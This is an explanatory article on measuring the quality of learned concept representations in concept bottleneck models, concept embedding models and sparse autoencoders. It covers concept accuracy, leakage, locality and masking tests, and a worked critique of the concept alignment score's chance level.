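# Measuring the Quality of Learned Concept Representations

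## What concept representations are and what can be measured about them

A concept representation is a part of a neural network's internal state that is supposed to stand for one concept, meaning a property a person can name and recognise in an input, such as a colour, shape or topic. Often it is a single number. When it is a vector (a list of numbers), it is called a concept embedding. Engineers build some networks to contain such parts, and researchers look for them in other networks after training. In both cases, someone labels the part with a concept, and measuring its quality means checking whether it stands for that concept.

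### One photograph, two steps

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an image in two steps. A first network, the concept encoder, turns the pixels into one value per concept. For a photograph of a black bird, these might be 0.97 for "black wings", 0.94 for "black beak" and 0.10 for "large". A second network, the label predictor, receives only those values and outputs a species, in this case "crow". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes how to build such a model from an ordinary image classifier by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to match its concept's label. The model needs concept labels only during training, because afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

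*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a description paired with the set of objects that satisfy it. The concept "red", for example, pairs the description "red" with all red things. An object either belongs to the set or doesn't, but a model is usually unsure, and its output is then the probability that the object belongs. On this reading, an output of 0.97 for "black wings" is the model's probability that the photograph shows a black-winged bird.

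Suppose a birdwatcher looks at the photograph and sees that the bird is large. The birdwatcher can replace 0.10 with 1 and run the label predictor again. With every other value unchanged, the answer may change from "crow" to "raven", an example from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value to see how the task prediction changes. It changes a value inside the model and does not show what causes what in the world. As Koh and colleagues point out, swelling can help a model grade arthritis without causing the arthritis. The correction only makes sense, though, if the label predictor uses the number to represent what the birdwatcher means by "large". Much of the interest in measuring concept representations comes from this condition.

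### What passes through the bottleneck

CBMs differ in how the two networks learn. Koh and colleagues describe three schemes:

- Independent training fits the label predictor on the true concept labels, separately from the encoder.
- Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the label predictor on the encoder's outputs.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the task dominate, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier with no concept supervision left.

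They also differ in the kind of value that crosses from one network to the other. In the vocabulary of Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, a hard CBM passes on yes/no values and trains its two networks independently. A soft CBM trains them jointly and passes on probabilities. A logit CBM also trains jointly but passes on raw, unbounded scores, the numbers that a squashing function would otherwise convert into probabilities. (*Concept Embedding Models* uses "Boolean" and "Fuzzy" for bottlenecks of yes/no values and of probabilities.)

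Suppose the raw score for "black wings" is 3 for one photograph and 6 for another. A hard CBM passes on "yes" both times, a soft CBM passes on 0.953 and 0.998, and a logit CBM passes on 3 and 6. The concept's true label is "yes" in both cases, so any difference between the two values can carry information other than the label. If the model uses such information for its task, researchers call this leakage. Logits also complicate intervention, because an unbounded score has no natural value for "true" and whoever intervenes has to choose one.

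### Giving each concept a vector

A list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires, and a CBM that lacks a decisive concept loses task accuracy. One remedy is the hybrid CBM, which adds some unlabelled units to the bottleneck. The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead represents each concept with its own vector.

1. A shared network turns the image into an intermediate code.
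2. Two small layers turn that code into two vectors, an "active" embedding c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and an "inactive" embedding c⁻ for the case where it is absent.
3. A scoring function, the same one for all concepts, takes both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability:

   ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

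The mixed vectors of all the concepts, laid end to end, go to the label predictor.

In the black bird example, p = 0.1 for "large". Suppose the active embedding is (2, 0) and the inactive one is (0, 1), though real embeddings have more dimensions. The mixture is 0.1 · (2, 0) + 0.9 · (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). When the birdwatcher sets p to 1, the vector becomes the active embedding, (2, 0). To make the label predictor responsive to such changes, the designers set each concept's p to its true value during training with a fixed probability of 0.25.

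Anyone evaluating a CEM has to decide whether to measure its concept probabilities, its concept vectors or both. The model displays the probabilities as its explanation, but the label predictor uses the vectors. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the size Parisini and colleagues use, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, whereas a hard CBM would give it 112 yes/no values. A metric computed only from the probabilities can therefore miss most of the information available to the label predictor.

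### Concepts that arrive without names

In the setting described so far, people list the concepts before training. In the other setting, the model or an analysis tool first produces dimensions, and people then work out what each one represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends concept bottleneck models (CBMs) when the concepts of interest are known, and discovery methods when the aim is to find out what a model has learned, including concepts nobody thought to list.

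Word embeddings, a simple case, assign each word a vector learned from text. The positions in the vector have no labels. If the words with the highest values in position 40 were "cello", "oboe", "tuba" and "harp", a reader would be tempted to name that position "musical instruments".

In most networks single positions are less tidy, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to pull these apart. It rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few active "features" out of a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in a state x, setting negative values to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the state:

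x̂ = b + f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + …

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction in the network's internal space, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. Researchers applied SAEs to word embeddings in earlier work and to language models more recently, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

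Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without human labels, so researchers have to interpret their features afterwards. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. To interpret a feature, they studied the text passages that activated it most strongly. They named one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its passages mentioned the bridge. Ideally, a feature is monosemantic, which means that it responds to a single recognisable meaning.

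Some methods fall between the two settings. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, describe models that discover concepts using only the task labels. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) builds a CBM from concepts that an automated method first discovers and then names. Researchers have studied this kind of discovery less than supervised concept learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) attributes to a reluctance to give up fixed, labelled concepts.

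### Four tools

The metrics in use draw on a small stock of mathematics.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain a variable is. For a concept C, it is H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the values c that the concept can take. If half the photographs show white wings, the entropy is 1 bit. If one in ten does, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing "no" is usually right.

**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one variable, D, reduces the uncertainty about another, C: I(C; D) = H(C) − H(C | D), where H(C) is the entropy of C and H(C | D) is the entropy that remains once D is known. Suppose half of all birds have white bellies, and white wings occur on 90% of those birds and 10% of the rest. Half of all birds then have white wings, so the uncertainty about the wings is 1 bit. Knowing whether a bird's belly is white reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

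**AUC-ROC** is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for a "yes" changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two birds with white wings score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without score 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a white-winged bird with one of the others, and the white-winged bird scores higher in three of them, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. A representation that carries no information about the concept has an AUC-ROC of 0.5, the chance level.

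AUC-ROC is also used in place of mutual information, which is hard to compute for continuous or vector representations. In the 2023 metrics paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train a small network to predict a concept from the representation and report its AUC-ROC. This score is easy to compute, has fixed bounds and works for vectors of any length, but it depends on how well the small network learns. Parisini and colleagues instead estimate mutual information directly, from the distances between neighbouring examples.

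**Clustering** groups examples by how close together their representations lie, without using labels. Suppose six photographs score 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.97 for "white wings". If the evaluator sets the number of clusters to two, the three low scores form one group and the three high scores form the other. The evaluator then uses the labels to check whether each group is all "yes" or all "no". The concept alignment score averages such checks.

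### The datasets

Of the five datasets that recur in this literature, the standard one is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph was originally labeled for 312 attributes. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these and set their values by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a photograph can then carry labels for parts of the bird that it does not show. The "true" concept labels on CUB therefore often describe the species rather than the individual photograph, which affects every metric that relies on them.

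CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. *Concept Embedding Models* derives 256 classes from eight yes/no attributes but uses only six of them as concepts, so the concepts are deliberately incomplete.

The other three datasets are synthetic. Images in dSprites show a square, an ellipse or a heart at varying sizes, angles and positions, with five yes/no concepts. Images in 3dshapes show a coloured solid against a coloured wall and floor, with six yes/no concepts. Each example in TabularToy is seven numbers computed from three hidden variables. Each concept records whether one hidden variable is positive, and the task in Parisini and colleagues' version is to say whether at least two of them are. All three datasets come in variants that let an evaluator set how strongly the concepts depend on one another, which nobody can do for wing colour and beak colour in real birds. The evaluator therefore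 knows how well one concept should predict another.

### What an evaluator can ask

The simplest check is whether the representation predicts its label, which concept accuracy measures as the share of concept labels a model predicts correctly. Another check is whether examples that share the concept lie close together. This matters most for vectors, because you can tell little from a correct prediction about how the rest of the space is arranged.

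A learned concept representation can also contain more information than the concept's true label. The 2023 metrics paper treats a representation as pure when it predicts other concepts about as well as its own true label would, and no better. For example, "black wings" should predict "black beak" to some extent, since the two tend to occur together, but the representation is impure if the learned value for wings predicts the beak better than the true wing label could. The extra information may also concern the task itself, such as hints about the species.

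A concept can also be spread across several features. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that supervision constrains the values in the bottleneck but not how the network organises the features behind them, so a model may predict a concept accurately even when the features supporting it are fragmented or mixed. Similarly, several features in an SAE may each cover part of what a person would call one concept.

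Labels cannot show whether people see one meaning in a dimension. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), for instance, had participants name a set of images that illustrated a learned concept. Evaluators can also retrain a model from different random starting values and check whether the concept reappears. In a CBM, the labels fix which unit stands for which concept, but SAE features come in no particular order, so the evaluator must first match features between runs.

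| Question | Concept labels | People | Several trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation predict its label? | needed | no | no |
| Do examples of the concept group together? | needed | no | no |
| Does it carry anything extra? | needed, plus task labels for leakage | no | no |
| Is the concept in one place? | needed | no | no |
| Do people see one meaning in it? | no | needed, or an automatic substitute | no |
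| Does it reappear on retraining? | no | no | needed |

Four of the six rows depend on concept labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that very few real-world datasets include them. Someone evaluating an SAE on ordinary text therefore starts with the last two rows. To use the others, they need to label a sample or borrow a labelled dataset, then decide which feature to compare with which concept.

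## Checking concept accuracy and finding what it hides

Concept accuracy is the easiest metric to compute on a labelled dataset, and an evaluator should measure it first. If a representation cannot predict its own label, the later metrics are of little use, and some will even give it a good score. For example, the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues count only information beyond what the true label carries, so a unit that outputs pure noise gets a perfect score of zero.

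### Computing it on unbalanced labels

Concept accuracy is the share of yes/no predictions that match the labels, out of N × k predictions for N test images and k concepts. A probability counts as "yes" above 0.5, and a logit above 0. For a concept embedding model (CEM), the prediction is the probability p. A bare vector or a sparse autoencoder feature has no built-in threshold, so the evaluator has to fit a small classifier or choose a cut-off on separate data, and the score depends partly on that choice.

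Most concepts are absent from most images, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show white wings. A model that always answers "no" is right 900 times and has an accuracy of 90%, although it has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring the two groups separately:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true "yes" cases found + share of true "no" cases found)

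For the model that always answers "no", this is ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, the chance level. A model that finds 80 of the 100 white-winged birds and wrongly labels 90 of the other 900 as white-winged gets 80 + 810 = 890 photographs right.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Finds 80 of 100, with 90 false alarms | 89% | 85% | 0.59 |

Plain accuracy is higher for the useless model. The F1 score in the last column is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. It doesn't count correct "no" answers. AUC-ROC also reveals the useless model, because a constant output has an AUC of 0.5.

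Averaging accuracy over concepts can also hide failures. If one of 112 concepts occurs in 2% of images and the model never detects it, the average accuracy falls by only 2/112, or about 0.02 percentage points. It is safer to compute balanced accuracy or AUC for each concept and look at the lowest scores as well as the mean.

How good a concept accuracy of 0.91 on the CUB bird photographs is depends on the share of positive labels. If 10% of the labels were positive, always answering "no" would score 0.90, and the model would have removed only a tenth of the errors. If 20% were positive, this baseline would score 0.80, and the model would have removed 55% of the errors. The share also differs between versions of the dataset. Koh and colleagues raised it when they cut the 312 attributes to 112, because they dropped those that few species have. An evaluator should therefore count the positives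 in the exact label file used and report the baseline next to the accuracy.

Concept accuracy and AUC can rank models differently, as results from Saralajew and colleagues on CUB show. With the original per-image labels, a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) reached 80.2% concept accuracy and an AUC of 64.0%. A second model, which computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, had a lower accuracy of 74.8% but a higher AUC of 70.2%. The two models also differ in backbone and image cropping, so the results don't isolate the effect of model design.

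### Accuracy against which labels?

The usual CUB labels are identical for every image of a species, so a model that recognises the species can get every concept right without detecting each one in the image. Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with what annotators recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to annotations made with the highest certainty raised agreement only to about 84%.

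A model that followed the recorded evidence in each photograph would thus score about 82% against the species-level labels. The standard CBM and the CEM both scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score far above 82% only by predicting what is typical of the species, including features not visible in the photograph. The 82% is a rough reference point, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and some of those labels are wrong. Still, on this dataset a rise in concept accuracy from 93% to 95% may reflect only better species recognition.

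### Models with equal scores

Concept accuracy can miss large differences between models even when the labels are good and the classes are balanced. Parisini and colleagues showed this with three pairs of CBMs trained on synthetic data. Within each pair, concept and task scores are nearly identical. The last column gives the intervention score, which is the task accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus that of the model's own label predictor after all its concepts are corrected. λ is the weight on the concept error during training.

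| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
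| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

(The paper also prints task AUCs, but one of them is 0.201 for a model with perfect task accuracy, which is hard to reconcile, so they are left out here.)

A label predictor's accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.674 means that the last model gets at most 32.6% of its answers right after someone corrects its concepts, down from 100% before the correction. On TabularToy, accuracy falls from 99.1% to at most 69.9%, and on dSprites it falls from 96.5% to at most 86.1%.

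Accuracy doesn't detect this because it depends only on which side of the threshold a value falls. Suppose a model outputs 0.96 for white-winged birds with black beaks and 0.99 for white-winged birds with other beaks. Both values count as "yes", and accuracy is perfect. AUC is also perfect if every bird without white wings scores lower, because AUC depends only on how positives rank against negatives. But the label predictor can learn to distinguish 0.96 from 0.99 and infer the beak colour from the wing concept. When a person sets the value to 1, that signal disappears.

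Parisini and colleagues chose these pairs because their scores matched, so the table doesn't show how often such models occur in practice. The effect also appeared in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments with three independent concepts. A CBM passing on probabilities and one passing on logits had almost the same concept and task accuracy, but the logit model's concept values were correlated with one another.

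### A background colour that only the task reveals

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a case in which they knew the hidden information in advance. They used dSprites images, in which five independent concepts fully determine which of eight classes an image belongs to. They assigned each class its own background shade and applied it to a random 75% of the training images. They then trained one CBM on these images and an identical one on the originals.

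During training, the model with coloured backgrounds had higher validation accuracy on the task than the other model and about the same concept accuracy. On clean test images, both models still predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy, but the model trained on coloured backgrounds predicted the class poorly.

The model predicts the class poorly even though it gets the concepts right and the class follows from them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conjecture that its concept values also encode the background shade, and that its label predictor relies on that shade. Their impurity scores, which measure how much a learned concept reveals about other concepts, were indeed higher for this model. High concept accuracy on clean data therefore does not rule out a shortcut. To detect one, the evaluator needs a test set without the shortcut, where good concept accuracy combined with poor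 task accuracy suggests that the model relies on it.

### High task accuracy from meaningless concepts

The experiments so far used concepts that were relevant to the task. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used concepts that were not. They studied CBMs that need no human concept labels because a vision-language model, a network that places images and text in a shared space, supplies the target values. The target for "striped fur" on a photograph is the similarity between the photograph's vector and the vector for those words. Even a meaningless string of letters gets a target this way.

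Tapli and colleagues exploited this by replacing the concept list with terms from Roman law, and then with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, CBMs with a linear concept encoder still classified more than 85% of the images correctly.

If f(x) is the image's vector, a linear encoder computes the concepts as W₁f(x), and a linear label predictor computes the class scores as W₂W₁f(x). The product W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, so the whole model is a linear classifier on f(x). With enough concepts, the concept values preserve all the information in the original vector, whatever the concepts are named. For example, if the vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the "concepts" are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, the label predictor can recover x₁ as (a + b)/2 and x₂ as (a − b)/2.

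As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept encoder. Replacing relevant concepts with random words then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 percentage points, from about 85% to around 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The non-linear step makes the model sensitive to its concept list, but a good deal of class information still gets through when the list is meaningless.

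Swapping the concept list and retraining is a useful control because it needs no concept labels. If task accuracy hardly changes, that accuracy is not evidence that the model uses the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. For each image, they turn the 100 highest concept similarities into a probability distribution and compute its entropy, assuming that a good concept set produces a few strong matches and many weak ones. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings, against a maximum of ln 100 ≈ 4.61. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-annotated attributes and 4.55 for random strings. The values also depend on the vision-language model, so no single cut-off separates good concept sets from bad ones.

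### Tests that change or locate the evidence

The experiments above show that a model can predict a concept from the wrong evidence, or pass on information beyond the concept itself. Several tests check directly for the wrong evidence by changing part of the input or by locating the part of the image that a concept score comes from. These tests mostly suit visual concepts with a definite location, and the main obstacle to using them is the annotation they require.

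| Test | What the evaluator does | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard accuracy | Replaces the background and recomputes accuracy | Concept labels and object outlines |
| Worst-case locality | Searches for changes elsewhere in the image that move the concept score most | The region of each concept |
| Same-concept comparison | Compares images that share a concept label | Concept labels only |
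| Masking | Hides the concept's region, then an unrelated one | Part centres or bounding boxes |
| Concept location | Checks whether the concept's heatmap covers the right part | Part centres |

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) introduced **hard accuracy** in *Probing the Probes*. They studied probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a network's internal state, using the image classifier ResNet50. To show that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned its concept, they first trained a standard probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected images without horses that it mistook for horse images. They then trained a second probe to separate those images from other horse-free images. Although these second probes were trained without any images of their concept, they detected it with an average accuracy of 74% across 148 concepts, compared with 81%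 for the standard probes. Both kinds of probe apparently respond to much the same surroundings, such as grass and fences for horses.

To compute hard accuracy, the evaluator cuts the object out of each test image and pastes it onto a random image that does not contain the concept. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551 on this test, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had trained to match the object's outline started lower, at 0.633, but fell only to 0.590. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have favored the standard probes, which depend more on the background.

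Some of the drop may occur because a horse pasted into a kitchen looks unnatural. The cut edges or the odd combination can cause errors even in a network that had been using the horse. Pasting some of the horses onto other pastures would help to separate this effect from reliance on the background. The test also can't detect shortcuts inside the outline, such as judging a bird's wing colour from its head.

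**Locality tests** check for those finer shortcuts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that suffices to predict it. For "black tail", that would be the pixels of the tail. The paper proposes three ways to test whether features outside this region affect a model's concept predictions.

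The harshest is a worst-case search. For concept j and image x, it looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

|g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|

where g(x)ⱼ is the model's score for the concept and x′ must equal x inside the local region. The final score averages these maxima over all concepts. Raman and colleagues call it "locality leakage", although it does not measure leakage in the sense of hidden task information. They ran it on synthetic pictures of triangles and squares, where the shape in one position says nothing about the shape in another, so the training data offered no shortcut to learn. All the models reached 100% concept accuracy. Even so, the score was at least 0.4 for every model and reached 1.0 for a seven-layer CBM, which means that changes elsewhere in the picture could flip a concept from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". A CEM scored 0.72. Deeper concept encoders did worse even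 when Raman and colleagues held the number of parameters constant.

A high score shows that the model is sensitive to irrelevant pixels, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them in natural photographs, because the search produces patterns that no camera would record. Such patterns are known to fool ordinary image classifiers as well.

The same-concept comparison avoids artificial images. For each image, it finds the real image with the same label for concept j whose score for that concept differs most. With half of the possible concept combinations in the training data, the average difference fell to 0.06 on synthetic pictures and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. More varied training data seems to help. However, the comparison is a loose test of locality. Two photographs of black-tailed birds also differ in the tail itself, and because the formula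 takes a maximum, one badly misjudged image is enough to raise the measured difference.

Masking is the easiest of the three to interpret. The evaluator blacks out the concept's own region and records how much the score changes, then does the same with the region of an unrelated concept. If the model relies on the right region, the score should change a lot with the first mask and barely with the second.

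| Model | CUB, own region | CUB, unrelated region | COCO, own region | COCO, unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, covering a bird's tail changes the predicted tail colour little more than covering another part does. The CEM's smaller numbers do not indicate better behaviour, because its scores barely respond to either mask. Raman and colleagues also report masking scores for the synthetic pictures, 0.500 and 0.052 for the seven-layer CBM, although they write in the caption that they did not run the test there. If those numbers are correct, the model that failed the worst-case search completely does well on masking, so an evaluator should not treat the tests as interchangeable.

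Saralajew and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they used a blur instead of a black patch. Blurring the part that a concept refers to lowered the CEM's score for that concept by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the concept scores displayed to the user hardly reflected a change in the image that often affected the prediction.

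**Concept-location metrics** leave the image alone and examine where a concept's score comes from. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested post-hoc CBMs, which take an already trained classifier and find a direction for each concept in its internal space. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Weight the network's last spatial feature maps by the concept's direction, which gives a heatmap for that concept.
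2. Keep the most strongly activated part of the heatmap, for instance the top twelfth of the image.
3. Check whether the annotated centre of the relevant body part lies inside it.

CUB provides the centres of 12 body parts, which Aysel and colleagues could match to 89 of the 112 concepts. The others, such as overall size, have no single location. The table below shows the results for the concept that contributed most to each prediction. Its last column is the share of part centres that a randomly placed region of the same size would contain if the centres were spread evenly over the image.

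| Share of image kept | Part centre inside | Random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The heatmaps do only slightly better than random placement, and even this comparison may overstate their accuracy. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a heatmap that always highlighted the centre would also do better than the random placement in the last column.

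Aysel and colleagues pair this with a concept existence metric, which checks whether the concepts that matter most for a prediction are present in the image according to its labels. The top concept was present in 49.3% of all test images and in 55.4% of the correctly classified ones. In one photograph of an American redstart, the model's most important concept was "white throat", though the bird's throat is black. However, the metric can record an error when a model reasonably relies on a concept's absence. In a post-hoc CBM, a concept's value can be negative, and a negative value multiplied by a negative weight counts in favour of a class, so the absence of a white throat may support the prediction.

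Poor location scores can result from the training labels rather than the model's design. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same patch-based model once on species-level labels and once on per-image labels, and counted a hit when a concept's strongest patch lay close to the right body part. With species-level labels, the hit rate was 80% for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. All photographs of a species share one list of concepts, so the head, which is the best clue to the species, also helps predict every concept on the list. With per-image labels, the rates were 59% and 46%, though tail and leg concepts still reached only 8% and 4%. An evaluator who finds concepts in the wrong place should therefore check how the labels were made before attributing the problem to the architecture.

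## Measuring whether examples of a concept cluster together

Two concept embedding models (CEMs) could have the same concept accuracy for white wings but arrange their white-wings vectors differently. One might place the vectors for white-winged birds together, well away from those for other birds, while the other might place them in small groups among the vectors for dark-winged birds.

The concept alignment score (CAS) measures whether images with similar vectors for a concept also have the same label for that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced it with the CEM to generalise concept accuracy to vectors. It groups examples, unlike methods that group a network's filters to see how many share a concept.

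### How to compute the concept alignment score

1. Choose one concept, such as "white wings", and collect its vector for each of the N test images.
2. Divide the images into two clusters with k-medoids. This algorithm picks k of the images as centres and assigns every other image to its nearest centre, looking for centres that keep the total distance small.
3. Use the true labels to compute the homogeneity of the clusters, as defined below.
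4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 52 clusters, 102 clusters and so on up to N.
5. Average the results over all cluster counts, and then over all concepts.

The full definition uses every cluster count from 2 to N. The steps of 50 are only a shortcut, but they save a lot of time. Even with them, evaluation on the CUB bird dataset, which has 5,794 test images, requires 116 clusterings for each of the 112 concepts, or 12,992 in total.

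Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, introduced homogeneity to evaluate clusterings of documents and of speech data. For concept labels C and clusters K, it is

h = 1 − H(C | K) / H(C)

where H(C) is the entropy of the labels over all test images, and H(C | K) is the entropy that remains once the cluster is known. To get H(C | K), compute the entropy of the labels inside each cluster and average these values, weighting each cluster by its share of the images. If every cluster contains only "yes" or only "no" images, nothing remains uncertain and h = 1. If every cluster has the same mix of labels as the whole test set, h = 0.

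An evaluator should use this standard definition, not the one in the appendix of the CEM paper. The appendix multiplies H(C | K) by the number of clusters and divides the label counts in H(C) by 2 instead of N. For the first clustering in the example below, its formulas give a homogeneity of 1.41, although the score cannot exceed 1. The 2 may come from a slip in the original definition, where Rosenberg and Hirschberg divide by n, their symbol for the number of classes, when they evidently mean the number of examples. The CEM paper's published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the code probably used the standard entropies.

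The evaluator must also choose which numbers represent a concept. For a CEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the concept's mixed embedding. For Boolean and Fuzzy concept bottleneck models (CBMs), they use the raw score before it is converted to a yes/no value (Boolean) or a probability (Fuzzy). The CAS of a Boolean CBM is therefore computed from scores that the label predictor never receives. The yes/no values would not work because every image would fall on one of two points, which no algorithm could meaningfully divide into 52 clusters.

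In a hybrid CBM, the unlabelled units belong to no particular concept, so each concept's vector consists of all of them plus the concept's own unit. On CUB, the CAS forms its clusters from vectors of 1 number in a Boolean or Fuzzy CBM, 16 in a CEM and 1,681 in a hybrid CBM.

### An example with eight images

Suppose that four of eight test images show white wings. The label entropy H(C) is then 1 bit.

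If the eight images are split into two clusters of four, with three white-winged birds in one and one in the other, each cluster has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so h = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If they are split into four pairs, one with only white-winged birds, one with none and two mixed, the mixed pairs have an entropy of 1 bit each and contain half the images, so H(C | K) = 0.5 and h = 0.50. If each image has its own cluster, no cluster can be mixed, so h = 1.

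These three values average 0.56, even though the vectors in this example hardly separate the two kinds of bird. The last clustering would have scored 1 for any vectors.

### The chance level is about one half

Rosenberg and Hirschberg noted in 2007 that putting each data point in its own cluster guarantees perfect homogeneity. *Homogeneity*, a documentation page for the programming library Rubix ML, advises against using homogeneity to tune a model because it improves as the number of clusters grows. The CAS includes this effect because it averages over cluster counts up to N.

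The size of the effect can be calculated from the definition. Suppose that the vectors carry no information about the concept and that each cluster contains two images. If the concept is present in half the images, the two labels in a cluster differ half the time, so the remaining entropy is 0.5 bits on average and the expected homogeneity is 0.50. If the concept is present in 10% of images, the labels differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of pairs. The entropy then falls from 0.47 bits to 0.18 bits on average, and the expected homogeneity is 0.62.

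The same calculation for other cluster sizes gives these expected scores for a large test set:

| Images per cluster | Concept in 50% of images | Concept in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average over all cluster counts | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The averages are high because the cluster counts are evenly spaced between 2 and N, so in half of the clusterings the average cluster contains fewer than two images. For the balanced concept, the expected score rises linearly from 0.5 to 1 over that half, with a mean of 0.75. The mean over the other half is 0.23, so the overall mean is 0.49.

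A CAS of 0.50 for a balanced concept is thus close to the score of pure noise. To put chance at zero, the evaluator can rescale:

corrected CAS = (CAS − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.61 for the balanced concept and (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52 for the rarer one. Averages over different sets of concepts are therefore hard to compare without this correction.

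Real k-medoids clusters differ in size, which shifts the chance level somewhat, especially for rare concepts. It is safer to estimate chance by shuffling the concept labels among the images and recomputing the homogeneity for the same clusters. This adds little computation, since the clustering is the slow part. The shuffle also accounts for details such as the final number of clusters, which matter in small test sets. With 600 images, for example, steps of 50 end at 552 clusters. The chance level for a balanced concept is 0.45 if the evaluator stops there and 0.49 if the evaluator adds a final clustering with 600 clusters.

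It also helps to plot homogeneity against the number of clusters, alongside the curve for shuffled labels. With few large clusters, homogeneity shows whether the concept organises the space as a whole. As the number of clusters grows, the score comes to depend on whether close neighbours share a label, and eventually only on the number of clusters.

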